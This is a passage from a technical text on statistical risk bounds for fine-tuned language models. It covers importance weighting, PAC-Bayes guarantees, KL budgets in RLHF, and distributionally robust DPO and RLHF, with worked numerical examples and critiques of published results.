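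Using the same prompts for both models removes some of the noise. In the earlier example, harm rises from 1% to 3% on one prompt and from 20% to 40% on the other. If each prompt makes up half the traffic and each model gives one response per prompt, the variance of the difference is 0.228 with shared prompts and 0.263 with separate prompts for each model. The reduction is proportionally larger with many responses per prompt, when the variances are about 0.008 and 0.043.

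### Reusing labelled reference responses

Labels are often the expensive part. A developer who already has labels for the reference model's responses may want to estimate a new policy's risk without collecting more. Importance weighting does this by multiplying each recorded cost by the density ratio w:

R̂(π) = (1/n)·Σ wᵢcᵢ.

The estimate is unbiased if the reference model gives positive probability to every response that π can produce. In work on recommendation and advertising systems, the policy that produced the data is called the logging policy, and this estimator is called inverse propensity scoring.

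The average of (wᵢ − 1)cᵢ, which is the weighted average cost minus the average recorded cost, estimates the risk gap. For costs between 0 and 1, its variance is at most χ²/n. With 1,000 labels, the standard error could therefore be as high as 0.22 for best-of-100 sampling and 0.73 for the Gaussian RLHF optimum with the same gain, whose χ² is about 540.

Long responses make this worse, because the density ratio is a product over tokens. If the tokens are independent and each has a χ² of 0.01, then 1 + χ² for the whole response is about 145 at 500 tokens and about 21,000 at 1,000 tokens.

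The estimate may also be badly wrong without any sign of it in the sample variance. Suppose a harmful response has probability one in 100,000 under the reference model and 10% under the new policy. A sample of 1,000 labelled responses from the reference model misses it 99% of the time, and the estimate then leaves out ten percentage points of harm. The sample variance looks small because the sample lacks the response with the huge weight. Checking whether the weights average about 1 helps partially, since here they would average about 0.9.

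A simple change can reduce the variance. Since w averages to 1 under the reference model, we can subtract any constant a from the costs and add it back afterwards:

a + (1/n)·Σ wᵢ(cᵢ − a).

The best baseline a depends on what the policy has changed. The table gives the standard error from 1,000 labels for the two policies used earlier, one that raises harm to 8.05% and one that only favours lists over prose. The second policy moves probability only between harmless responses, so w is 1.8 on lists, 0.2 on prose and still 1 on the harmful response.

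| Baseline a | Policy with 8.05% harm | Policy that favours lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| 1/2 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.025 |

A baseline of 0 works well if the large weights fall on harmless responses, and a baseline of 1 if they fall on harmful ones. In *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2022) found that the middle value gave the most consistent results in their bounds.

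### Clipping the weights

Developers often cap w at some value M, which limits the variance but introduces bias. The direction of this bias matters for safety, and it depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 0, capping the weights makes harm look rarer than it is. A cap of 2, for example, gives an estimate of 2% for the policy whose true rate of harm is 8.05%. With a baseline of 1, the cap reduces the amount subtracted for harmless responses, so the estimated risk can only go up. A cap of 1.5 then gives 15.9% for the policy that favours lists, although its true rate is 1%.

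An upper bound on risk can remain valid despite an error of the second type, but not of the first. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026) use this in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* to show that their guarantee still holds under clipping when returns are never negative.

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, replace the hard cap with a logarithm. Their bound has a short proof. Let v = w(1 − c), which averages to 1 − R(π) under the reference model, and fix some λ > 0 before seeing the data. Because the n records are independent, the product of the terms 1 + λvᵢ has expected value

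(1 + λ(1 − R(π)))ⁿ.

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(π) ≤ 1 − [exp(A − log(1/δ)/n) − 1]/λ, where A is the average of log(1 + λvᵢ).

This bound needs no upper limit on the weights. With λ = 0.1, 1,000 labels and 95% confidence, a typical sample gives an upper limit on harm of 11.4% for the policy with 8.05% harm, and 7.2% for the policy that favours lists. For the second policy, the KL divergence alone gives a limit of about 18%, so labels on old responses can make the limit much tighter.

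Sakhi and Aouali derive the logarithm by looking for the best modification of the weights. If the bound uses only the second moment of the weighted costs, the best modification is a form of clipping. If it uses all moments, no clipping is needed and the logarithm appears in the bound itself.

### Counterfactual risk minimisation

A developer who searches for the policy with the lowest estimated risk will tend to find one whose estimate is too low by chance. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) responded by penalising estimates with high variance, an approach they called counterfactual risk minimisation. They minimise

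R̂(π) + k·√(V̂/n),

where V̂ is the sample variance of the clipped, weighted costs and k > 0 sets the size of the penalty.

Faury and colleagues (2020) connected this rule to distributionally robust optimisation. Suppose an adversary can give the n records unequal weights, as long as their χ² divergence from equal weights is at most k²/n. By the Cauchy-Schwarz argument used earlier for χ², the largest weighted average the adversary can reach is exactly R̂(π) + k·√(V̂/n), provided this doesn't require negative weights. This ambiguity set surrounds the observed data, so it represents sampling error and shrinks as data accumulate, unlike a KL budget around the reference model.

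Using 1,000 labels and k = 1.64 adds about 0.042 to the estimate for the policy with 8.05% harm when the baseline is 0. This corresponds to a χ² radius of only 0.0027. Setting k = 1.64 gives roughly 95% confidence for one policy in a large sample, but it doesn't account for a search over many policies.

The original theory accounts for the search with a measure of the complexity of the whole policy class, but Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin point out that nobody can compute this measure even for simple classes. Developers therefore tune k on held-out data, using the same noisy estimator that the penalty was supposed to correct, and lose the guarantee. Sakhi and colleagues cite experiments in which the method failed to improve on the logging policy.

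The variance penalty also has a loophole. London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, note that a policy can get zero variance by avoiding every logged action. Their estimator gives such a policy zero reward, so the rule does not favour it. But with a baseline of 0 and costs that represent harm, the same policy would have an estimated harm of zero, the lowest possible, only because none of its responses had been labelled.

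### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") gives a guarantee that still holds after the developer has used the data to search among policies. The guarantee applies to a distribution over policies instead of a single policy. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a distribution P, called the prior, over the model's parameters θ. After seeing the data, the developer may choose any other distribution Q, called the posterior. Neither distribution has to come from Bayes' rule.

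Let R(θ) be the true risk of the policy with parameters θ, and let R̂(θ) be its average cost on n sampled prompts. The proof uses the Donsker-Varadhan formula again, this time for parameters. For costs between 0 and 1 and any fixed κ > 0, Hoeffding's lemma shows that exp(κ(R(θ) − R̂(θ))) has an expected value of at most exp(κ²/(8n)) for each θ. This remains true after averaging over P, because P does not depend on the data. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

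E_P[exp(κ(R(θ) − R̂(θ)))] ≤ exp(κ²/(8n))/δ.

Applying Donsker-Varadhan with f = κ(R − R̂) and dividing by κ gives

E_Q[R(θ)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(θ)] + [KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)]/κ + κ/(8n).

The only random event in the proof concerns P. When it occurs, the inequality holds for every Q simultaneously, including one chosen after a long search through the data.

With the best κ, the two added terms sum to √((KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/(2n)). The developer must choose κ in advance or accept a slightly looser bound. For 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the sum is 0.04 if Q equals P, 0.08 if the divergence is 10 nats and 0.71 if it is 1,000 nats.

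For a large network the divergence can be very large. If P and Q are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ for every parameter, then KL(Q‖P) is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². If fine-tuning moves each of a billion parameters by 0.001 and σ is 0.01, the divergence is 5 million nats. Keeping the added terms below 0.1 would then take about 250 million prompts. A larger σ reduces the divergence but adds more noise to the parameters, which may ruin the policy.

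When a developer tests a finished model on fresh prompts, the Hoeffding interval for the paired difference holds regardless of how many parameters the model has or how it was trained, so the developer doesn't need a PAC-Bayes bound. PAC-Bayes matters when developers evaluate a model on the same data they used to train or select it.

### The two KL divergences

A PAC-Bayes bound uses the KL divergence between distributions over parameters, whereas RLHF penalises the KL divergence between distributions over responses. The two are easy to confuse because both are measured from a fixed reference.

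An inequality connects them in one direction. Let π_Q be the policy that draws parameters from Q for each response and then samples the response from the resulting model, and define π_P in the same way. Going from parameters to a response is the same random procedure in both cases, and such a procedure can't increase KL. Therefore, for every prompt,

KL(π_Q(·|x)‖π_P(·|x)) ≤ KL(Q‖P).

The reverse inequality fails. Reordering a network's hidden units, together with their connections, changes its parameters but not its responses. Narrow Gaussian distributions around the two sets of parameters can have a very large divergence even though they produce identical response distributions.

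Substituting the RLHF penalty into a PAC-Bayes bound can therefore give a false guarantee. Suppose a policy has memorised 1,000 test prompts and never responds harmfully to them, but responds harmfully to all others 8.05% of the time. Its measured risk is zero, and it is at most 0.1 nats from the reference model on every prompt. Putting 0.1 nats into the PAC-Bayes formula would give a risk limit of 3.9%, about half the true rate. If the reference model's rate is 1%, the response KL still guarantees that the policy's rate can't exceed 8.05%, but it doesn't measure how well the test prompts represent the rest.

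### Certified improvement on the logging policy

The prior can be any distribution fixed before the data are collected, so it can be centred on the logging policy, the one that generated the data. London and Sandler do this, and the penalty in their bound is the squared distance between the new policy's parameters and the logging policy's. In their image classification experiments, this penalty did better than pulling the parameters towards zero whenever the logging policy was better than random. It was about as good as variance regularisation and faster to optimise.

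The bound is far too loose to certify these policies, although it led to a useful penalty. It uses a truncated estimator, which replaces any logged probability below a threshold τ with τ, and its error grows roughly like (1/τ)·√(KL/n). London and Sandler set τ = 0.01 in their experiments, and their Fashion-MNIST data had 59,000 records left after training the logging policy. With these values and an estimated risk of 0.5, the bound is above 2.5 even when the KL divergence is zero, but risk can't exceed 1.

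Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin wanted a bound tight enough to decide whether to deploy a new policy. They minimise the bound over policies and replace the logging policy only if the minimum is below the logging policy's risk. One of their bounds adapts an inequality by Catoni. Consider an example with ten actions, 57,000 records and a logging policy that picks at random and has an expected reward of 0.1. The new policy has an estimated reward of 0.7 and a parameter divergence of 100 nats, and τ = 0.1. A slightly tightened version of London and Sandler's older bound guarantees a reward of only 0.07, which is worse than random choice, while the Catoni-style bound guarantees 0.55.

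The difference comes mostly from the variance. The error in the older bound depends on the largest possible weighted reward, 1/τ, whereas the error in the new one depends on the estimated reward. The paper gives the new error a rate of 1/n, but the error shrinks like 1/√n when the bound's free parameter is set to its best value.

The experiments used four classification datasets converted into logged decisions, with logging policies that ranged from nearly random to sharply peaked. At 95% confidence, the older bound never certified an improvement. The Catoni bound certified one in most cases but sometimes failed when the logging policy was peaked. A third bound, which uses the middle baseline from the table above, always certified an improvement. The bounds that gave the best guarantees also produced the policies with the lowest true risk on test data.

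Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, also obtained informative guarantees for neural network policies trained on logged data, though the bounds they tested for online learning were loose. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) extends the logarithmic method to data that arrive in batches, so developers can retrain on all past records. This setting is closer to repeated rounds of fine-tuning.

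The same certificates are hard to apply to language models because the number of possible responses is so large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10¹⁴ three-token responses. Almost any long response has a probability far below a usable τ, so truncation reduces its weight, and therefore the estimated reward, nearly to zero. Capping the density ratio avoids this problem, but London and Sandler explain that their proof doesn't cover it, because the proof requires the estimate to be linear in the policy. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, develops smoother modifications of the weights with PAC-Bayes guarantees. The largest datasets in that thesis have about a million actions, far fewer than the number of three-token responses.

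### Sampling error in RLHF

For RLHF, Tang and colleagues bound the generalisation gap defined at the start, given n prompts with K responses each, and split it into three parts.

The sampling error comes from having finitely many prompts and responses. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the developer clips each log ratio log(π/π_ref) to between −B and B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sampling error is at most

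(1 + 2βB)·[√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))].

With β = 0.05, B = 10, 1,000 prompts, K = 4 responses per prompt and 95% confidence, the error bound is about 0.14. The factor 1 + 2βB, which is 2 here, is the range of a single response's contribution. Increasing K reduces only the term for response sampling, so the bound would still be 0.094 with unlimited responses per prompt.

By the lemma from the previous section, the reward error is at most √(1 + χ²) times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution. Using more test prompts does not reduce this error.

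The clipping error is at most

β·E_π[(|log(π/π_ref)| − B)⁺],

the average amount that clipping removes, multiplied by β. This error is also independent of the sample size. The earlier Gaussian RLHF optimum has log ratios with mean 3.14 and standard deviation 2.51. A threshold of 10 then contributes only about 0.0001 to the error, and a threshold of 5 contributes 0.017.

These bounds apply to a policy chosen independently of the test sample. Tang and colleagues also prove a PAC-Bayes version, which replaces log(4/δ) with KL(Q‖P) + log(8/δ). If a developer uses the sample to choose one of M existing checkpoints, with a uniform prior over them, KL(Q‖P) is log M. Choosing among 20 checkpoints raises the sampling error in the example from 0.14 to 0.19, a modest increase compared with that for a distribution over a billion parameters.

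### Choosing a clipping threshold and a budget

A lower threshold reduces the sampling error but increases the clipping error. Tang and colleagues balance the two by setting the derivative of their sum to zero. If α is the bracketed term in the sampling bound, the best threshold clips a fraction 2α of the responses. In the example α is 0.07, so the rule clips the most extreme 14% of log ratios. For the Gaussian policy, the threshold is then B ≈ 5.9, which lowers the combined sampling and clipping error from 0.141 to 0.120. With 100,000 prompts, the rule would clip 1.4%. Tang and colleagues call the rule a heuristic when the threshold comes from the same sample, because the theorem assumes a fixed threshold.

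The rule is a poor guide for a developer who wants to bound harm using the measured KL. At B ≈ 5.9, the average log ratio for the Gaussian policy falls from 3.14 to about 2.96 nats, so the developer would underestimate the distance from the reference model. The clipped responses are mostly those whose probability has risen most, which are the ones that matter for rare harms. It would be safer to use a clipped estimate for training and an unclipped one for the risk bound, with a larger sample to control the noise.

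Tang and colleagues also ask how to divide a computing budget. If every response costs the same and new prompts are free, the bound favours one response per prompt. In practice, the model must process each new prompt before it can respond, and further responses can reuse that work. The best number of responses per prompt is then

K = (cost of processing a prompt / cost of generating a response)^(2/3),

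or 1 if the formula gives less. A cost ratio of 8 gives K = 4.

A refinement uses the actual variances, setting K to the square root of the product of the cost ratio and the ratio of within-prompt to between-prompt variance. For the paired difference in the earlier two-prompt example, this variance ratio is 27, so a cost ratio of 8 gives about 15 responses per prompt from each model. But if people have to label every response, labelling dominates the cost and the best K drops back towards 1.

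### Stability when the reward is known

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) use algorithmic stability to study a policy whose objective is measured on the same n prompts it was trained on. A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training prompt barely changes the resulting policy's performance on any prompt. The policy then can't have adapted much to the particular sample.

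They assume that the true reward is known, that it is a linear function of fixed features of the prompt and response, and that the KL penalty is exact. They also need a coverage condition, which requires the features of any new response to lie almost entirely within the directions that vary in the training data, with a remainder that shrinks like 1/n. Under these assumptions, the trained policy's penalised objective falls short of the best possible value by order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. As with the guarantee of Zhao and colleagues, this shortfall also limits how much worse than the reference model the trained policy can be.

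The rate doesn't depend directly on the number of features, but the constants are large. If the feature vectors and the reward's parameter vector have length at most 1, rewards lie between −1 and 1. With 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the explicit sampling terms in the theorem then add up to about 1.9, before counting the stability term. The stability term grows when the training data varies little along some directions in feature space.

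Li and colleagues extend the result to gradient methods. After T steps, full gradient ascent adds an error of order T^(−1/4), and the stochastic version adds one of order T^(−1/8). Matching the 1/√n rate therefore takes n² steps with full gradients or n⁴ with stochastic ones, which for 1,000 prompts means a million or a trillion. More training improves stability in this setting, contrary to the standard analysis for non-convex problems, because the known reward has no errors to exploit and every prompt moves the policy towards the same ideal parameters. The theory therefore can't explain overoptimisation, which Tang and colleagues' reward term at least allows for.

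### Bounds computed on real systems

The informative certificates described here apply to classifiers that choose among a limited set of labels and to the simulated control tasks in Zitouni and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues checked their rates in simulations with 24 and 32 features, not on a language model. Tang and colleagues derive bounds and design rules in their main text but don't evaluate them on a language model there.

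A developer could calculate the sampling term for a real model, as in the example above, and estimate the clipping term from unclipped log ratios. The reward term is harder to estimate because it requires the reward model's mean squared error against the true reward, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge is usually not observable from pairwise preferences. If people can score the true cost of individual responses, the developer can estimate that error, but could also use the same scores to compare the two models directly. With 1,000 prompts, that comparison gives the risk gap to within 0.086 without a reward model.

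## Changes in prompts and in human preferences

Developers measure the KL divergence on training prompts and learn rewards from one group of raters. Users may send different prompts and have different preferences. The bounds on the risk gap can still hold under both changes, but only if the KL divergence is averaged over the prompts users send.

### Average KL and KL on each prompt

An average KL of 0.1 nats can mean 0.1 nats on every prompt, or 10 nats on 1% of prompts and none on the rest. On a prompt with 10 nats, the policy can produce in every response a harm that the reference model produces as rarely as once in 22,000 responses. While these prompts make up 1% of use, the risk gap is at most 0.01. If they grow to 20%, the average KL rises to 2 nats and the gap can reach 0.2, even though the model hasn't changed.

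We should expect RLHF to spread KL unevenly across prompts. The penalty is β per nat on every prompt, so the optimal policy moves furthest from the reference model where moving raises the proxy reward most. If a prompt's rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, its KL is σ²/(2β²), so tripling σ multiplies the KL by nine.

If no prompt becomes more than M times as common, the average KL grows at most M-fold. A limit on every prompt's KL would hold for any mixture of prompts, but developers can check it only on prompts they have tried. Building the limit into how the system chooses responses removes the need to check each prompt. For example, best-of-4 sampling has a KL of at most 0.64 nats and a density ratio of at most 4 on every prompt, so its risk is at most four times the reference model's on any mixture.

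### One budget for prompts and responses

Write D for the distribution of training prompts and D′ for the distribution of prompts in deployment. The log ratio for a prompt and its response together is a sum:

log[D′(x)π(y|x) / (D(x)π_ref(y|x))] = log[D′(x)/D(x)] + log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

Averaging over deployment gives the chain rule for KL:

total KL = KL(D′‖D) + E_D′[KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x))].

The first term measures the change in prompts, and the second measures the change in responses, averaged over deployment prompts. For costs between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality then gives

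R_D′(π) − R_D(π_ref) ≤ √(total KL/2),

where the subscripts say which prompts the risk refers to. This limits how much worse the fine-tuned model can be in deployment than the reference model was on the training prompts. The risk gap in deployment compares the two models on the same prompts, so the first term drops out:

R_D′(π) − R_D′(π_ref) ≤ √(E_D′[KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x))]/2).

A developer who knows only the training KL and the factor M can use √(M·KL/2).

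In the earlier two-prompt example, fine-tuning raises harm from 1% to 3% on one prompt and from 20% to 40% on the other. If the second prompt's share grows from 1% in training to half in deployment, the change in prompts adds 1.61 nats to the KL budget and the change in responses adds only 0.059. The total budget allows harm to rise by up to 91 percentage points. The actual rise is from 1.2% for the reference model on the training mix to 21.5% for the fine-tuned model on the deployment mix. The response term alone limits the gap between the two models on the deployment mix to 17 percentage points, and the actual gap is 11.

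Applying Pinsker's inequality to each prompt and then averaging never gives a looser bound than applying it to the average KL. If 20% of prompts have a KL of 10 nats and the rest have a KL of zero, the per-prompt method limits the risk gap to 0.2, while using the average KL of 2 nats gives a bound of 1.

Pinsker's bound also still holds when preferences change, because it applies to every cost function between 0 and 1. A measured risk gap, however, can change with preferences. The policy that raises the share of lists among harmless responses from 50% to 90% has a risk gap of zero if only harm counts. For people who hear the answers read aloud and can't follow lists, the gap could be as large as 0.396, close to Pinsker's limit of 0.427.

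### Robust DPO

Robust preference optimisation tries to prepare a model for such changes during training. Its ambiguity set surrounds the training data, whereas a KL budget on the policy surrounds the reference model. Each data point z contains a prompt, two responses and a label, so the set can include changes in any of these. The objective is

min over π of max over P of E_P[ℓ(z; π)],

where ℓ is the DPO loss and P ranges over distributions within a radius ρ of the data.

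Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, developed two versions, which measure the radius by KL divergence and by Wasserstein distance. The KL version, KLDPO, uses the same exponential tilt as the worst-case policy for a KL budget, with the DPO loss as the cost. The worst distribution gives comparison i a weight proportional to

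exp(ℓᵢ/τ).

The algorithm recomputes these weights at each step and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. It fixes τ instead of ρ, so the radius changes as the losses change.

For three comparisons with losses of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5, τ = 1 gives weights of 16%, 26% and 58%. With τ = 0.1, the third gets over 99.9%. Concentrating the weight this way helps if the third comparison represents a neglected group of users, but does damage if the rater made a mistake. The method also can't represent a preference that nobody in the data expressed, because it only reweights existing comparisons.

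The Wasserstein version, WDPO, lets the adversary alter the data points themselves, represented as vectors. Suppose it moves each zᵢ by a small amount, and the root-mean-square distance is at most ρ. To first order, the loss changes by the gradient times the movement, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the average loss rises by at most

ρ·√( (1/n)·Σ‖∇_z ℓ(zᵢ; π)‖² ).

WDPO adds this term to the DPO loss. Xu and colleagues justify it with a theorem that the approximation error is of order 1/n when ρ shrinks like 1/√n. A radius that shrinks this way suits sampling error, but a real difference between raters and users does not shrink as developers collect more data from the same raters.

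Their sample-complexity theorem assumes that the policy has the form π_θ(y|x) ∝ exp(θ·ψ(x,y)), with known features ψ of length at most 1 and parameters θ of length at most B. It also assumes that, under every distribution in the ambiguity set, the feature differences between paired responses have a mean square of at least v in every direction. Let θ_n minimise the robust loss on n comparisons and θ_rob minimise it on the whole population. For WDPO, with probability at least 1 − δ,

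‖θ_n − θ_rob‖² ≤ √( 8K²·log(2/δ) / (γ²v²n) ),

where K = |log σ(−4βB)| and γ = β²·σ(4βB)·σ(−4βB). The distance itself therefore shrinks like n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. KLDPO has the same rate, with an additional factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss.

With β = 0.1, B = 1, v = 0.1, a million comparisons and 95% confidence, the theorem's upper bound on the distance is 4.5, although no two allowed parameter vectors are more than 2 apart. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 4 trillion comparisons.

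The experiments support the method more strongly than this theorem does. In one, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that weighted anger at 0.1 and fear at 0.9, then evaluated it on mixtures with more anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and much worse further away, while both robust versions remained stable. In another, they trained a one-billion-parameter model on pairs of objectives from a reward model and tested it on five objectives, three of which it had not trained on. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five.

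They also trained larger models on preferences from the same reward model and tested them on a public leaderboard. The table gives some of their scores as percentages.

| Parameters | Method | Instruction following | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | DPO, stopped early | 48 | 8 | 35 | 17 |
| 1 billion | KLDPO, τ = 0.05 | 56 | 8 | 32 | 18 |
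| 1 billion | WDPO, ρ = 0.01 | 52 | 9 | 34 | 19 |
| 3 billion | DPO | 55 | 8 | 36 | 30 |
| 3 billion | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 74 | 19 | 35 | 32 |
| 3 billion | WDPO, ρ = 0.005 | 62 | 6 | 36 | 30 |
| 8 billion | DPO | 62 | 3 | 44 | 33 |
| 8 billion | KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | 75 | 22 | 36 | 37 |

Models trained with KLDPO follow instructions much better than those trained with DPO at every size, but at 8 billion parameters the KLDPO model scores 8 points lower on multistep reasoning. The leaderboard mostly tests abilities, so it is weak evidence of how the methods perform when preferences change. The main results also leave out the original models. After DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model scores lower in mathematics than the 1-billion-parameter one, so KLDPO's advantage there may come from preserving an ability that DPO damaged.

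The settings are also extreme. With τ = 0.005, a comparison whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. KLDPO may therefore work because it concentrates on the hardest examples, rather than because its ambiguity set resembles a plausible change in users.

### Robust RLHF

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) makes DPO and both stages of RLHF robust, with the radius ρ measured in total variation. Each training step draws a minibatch, finds the worst-case weights within the radius, and weights the gradient by them. In a minibatch of ten with ρ = 0.2, the comparison with the highest loss gets a weight of 0.3, the two with the lowest losses get zero, and the other seven keep 0.1. With ρ = 1, the highest-loss comparison gets all the weight.

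They prove that, for linear rewards, robust reward estimation comes within ε of the smallest worst-case loss after about 1/ε² steps, with minibatches of about 1/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. They prove a similar theorem for DPO. Robust policy optimisation takes only about log(1/ε) steps, but each step needs about 1/ε⁴ samples.

The proofs for reward estimation and DPO in the March 2025 version rely on a lemma that fails for total variation. According to the lemma, the average worst-case loss on a minibatch of n approaches the worst-case loss on the population at a rate of about √(log n/n). Suppose one comparison in a trillion has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. With ρ = 0.1, the worst distribution gives the rare comparison a probability of 0.1, so the robust loss is 0.1. A minibatch of a million almost never includes that comparison, so its robust loss is almost always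 zero. The average difference is therefore about 0.1, but the lemma limits it to about 0.015. A χ² set avoids the problem, because raising the rare comparison's probability to 0.1 would take a χ² of about 10 billion.

Mandal and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset, then tested it on other datasets. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, average accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.7% at ρ = 0.4. Most of the gain came from the reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 65.2% to 76.3%. Most of the gain in reasoning came from one of its seven subsets, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 71.1%. On the other six, changes in accuracy ranged from a 3.1-point loss to a 2.5-point gain.

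Robust policy optimisation, implemented with PPO and 5,000 training examples, showed a similar pattern. At ρ = 0.1, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 48.7% to 52.3%. Accuracy on the same reasoning subset rose from 14.1% to 38.3%, but it fell on the other six subsets.

For robust DPO, the table gives accuracy on the training distribution and on two other datasets, in per cent.

| Radius ρ | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
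|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 60.9 | 69.0 | 61.2 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.6 |
| 0.4 | 61.5 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| 0.8 | 65.6 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| 1.0 | 65.1 | 56.5 | 64.7 |

At ρ = 0.8, the gain on MT-Bench was a substantial 7 points, but accuracy on the training distribution also rose by nearly 5 points. Training for robustness to other distributions normally lowers that accuracy, so, as with KLDPO, training on hard examples may help for reasons unrelated to distribution shift. The best radius was 0.4 for the reward model, 0.1 for PPO and 0.8 for DPO. A developer who doesn't know the future distribution would have to choose the radius without these test results.

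### Choosing the radius

Sahu and Wells (2025), in *DRO-REBEL*, argue that no radius can both contain the true distribution and allow the fastest learning. They study robust versions of DPO and of REBEL, a method that fits changes in log-probability to differences in reward by least squares. Let Δ be the largest difference between the robust loss and the ordinary loss, α the curvature of the robust loss, and L a limit on how fast the loss can change. Their main theorem bounds the error in the parameters by a constant times

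(L/α)·√(log(1/δ)/n) + √(Δ/α).

For KL and χ² sets, Δ is of order √ρ, so the second term shrinks like n^(−1/2) only if ρ shrinks like 1/n². But random sampling alone creates a divergence of order 1/n between the data and the true distribution, so a set that small will usually exclude the true distribution. A set with a radius of order 1/n can contain it, but the bound on the error then shrinks only like n^(−1/4).

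| Distance | Radius needed to contain the true distribution | Radius needed for the n^(−1/2) rate |
|---|---|---|
| KL or χ² | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Total variation | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Wasserstein, d dimensions | n^(−1/d) | 1/n |

Sahu and Wells report the same trade-off in a simulation with 15 groups of users and χ² sets over the groups' shares. But the theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, and a more direct argument gives a tighter one. At the robust optimum, the gradient of the loss averages to zero under the worst distribution. If the gradient's length is at most L, then by the general χ² bound its average under the original distribution has length at most L√ρ. When the ordinary loss has curvature at least α, the robust and ordinary optima are therefore at most L√ρ/α apart. A radius ρ of order 1/n changes the parameters by at most order n^(−1/2), which is no more than ordinary sampling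 error.

For example, suppose 30% of 10,000 raters prefer formal answers, and we estimate this share by minimising squared error. A χ² radius of 3.84/n contains the true share with about 95% probability. Using this radius moves the robust estimate to 30.9%, a change of 1.96 standard errors, which shrinks like 1/√n. Sahu and Wells also give a lower bound that includes √(Δ/α), but its proof uses data concentrated on a single point. A KL or χ² set around such a distribution contains only that distribution, so the robust and ordinary losses are equal and the proof does not establish the bound for these sets.

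Sahu and Wells also apply their theorem to the two methods of Xu and colleagues, WDPO and KLDPO. The theorem improves the rate from n^(−1/4) to n^(−1/2) if the radius shrinks like 1/n for WDPO and 1/n² for KLDPO. As Sahu and Wells acknowledge, robustness then has a negligible effect in large samples, and the set no longer reliably contains the true distribution.

Containing the true distribution is harder for text than the KL and χ² rates suggest. KL and χ² sets around a sample include only reweightings of the sampled comparisons, and any sample misses almost all possible comparisons, so no finite radius is large enough. The 1/n rate applies when the number of groups is fixed, as in the simulation. Wasserstein sets can include new text, but in 50 dimensions the required radius shrinks by only about 24% as the sample grows from one comparison to a million. Sahu and Wells suggest smoothed versions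 of the Wasserstein distance, for which a radius that shrinks as 1/√n is enough in any dimension.

An uncertainty set that contains the raters' preference distribution may still exclude the users'. If 20% of raters prefer formal answers but 60% of users do, the KL divergence of the users' distribution from the raters' is 0.38 nats and the total variation distance is 0.4. Collecting more data does not reduce either figure. A developer could set the radius using the differences between user groups in past data, plus an allowance for sampling error.

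### Worst-case risk and worst-case risk gap

A low worst-case training loss doesn't imply a small risk gap. The reference model's DPO loss is log 2 on every comparison, so a robust loss below log 2 means that the policy fits the labels better than the reference model under every distribution in the set. But the loss covers only recorded responses. In the earlier example with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and a single comparison, the policy that gives the best response half the time and the worst response the other half has a DPO loss of zero under every reweighting of the data. Yet its average true reward is 0.5, compared with 0.675 for the reference model.

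Robust policy optimisation evaluates the policy's own responses, but which prompts it protects can depend on arbitrary constants in the rewards. For example, adding 5 to every reward on one prompt changes no preference, but it can make the adversary move its weight to a different prompt. Subtracting the reference model's average reward on each prompt removes this dependence and also changes the objective from worst-case risk to worst-case risk gap.

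The two objectives can favour different policies. Suppose two groups of users each send half of the prompts.

| Model | Risk, group A | Risk, group B | Average risk | Worst-case risk | Worst-case risk gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 30% | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 20% | 12% | 16% | 20% | +7 points |
| Policy 2 | 28% | 4% | 16% | 28% | −1 point |

Both policies have the same average risk. Minimising worst-case risk selects policy 1, which helps group A but more than doubles the harm to group B. Minimising the worst-case gap selects policy 2, which improves slightly on the reference model for both groups. The choice arises only because neither policy has the lower risk for both groups. A model flexible enough to treat every prompt separately could minimise risk on each one, and would then be optimal for every mixture of prompts.

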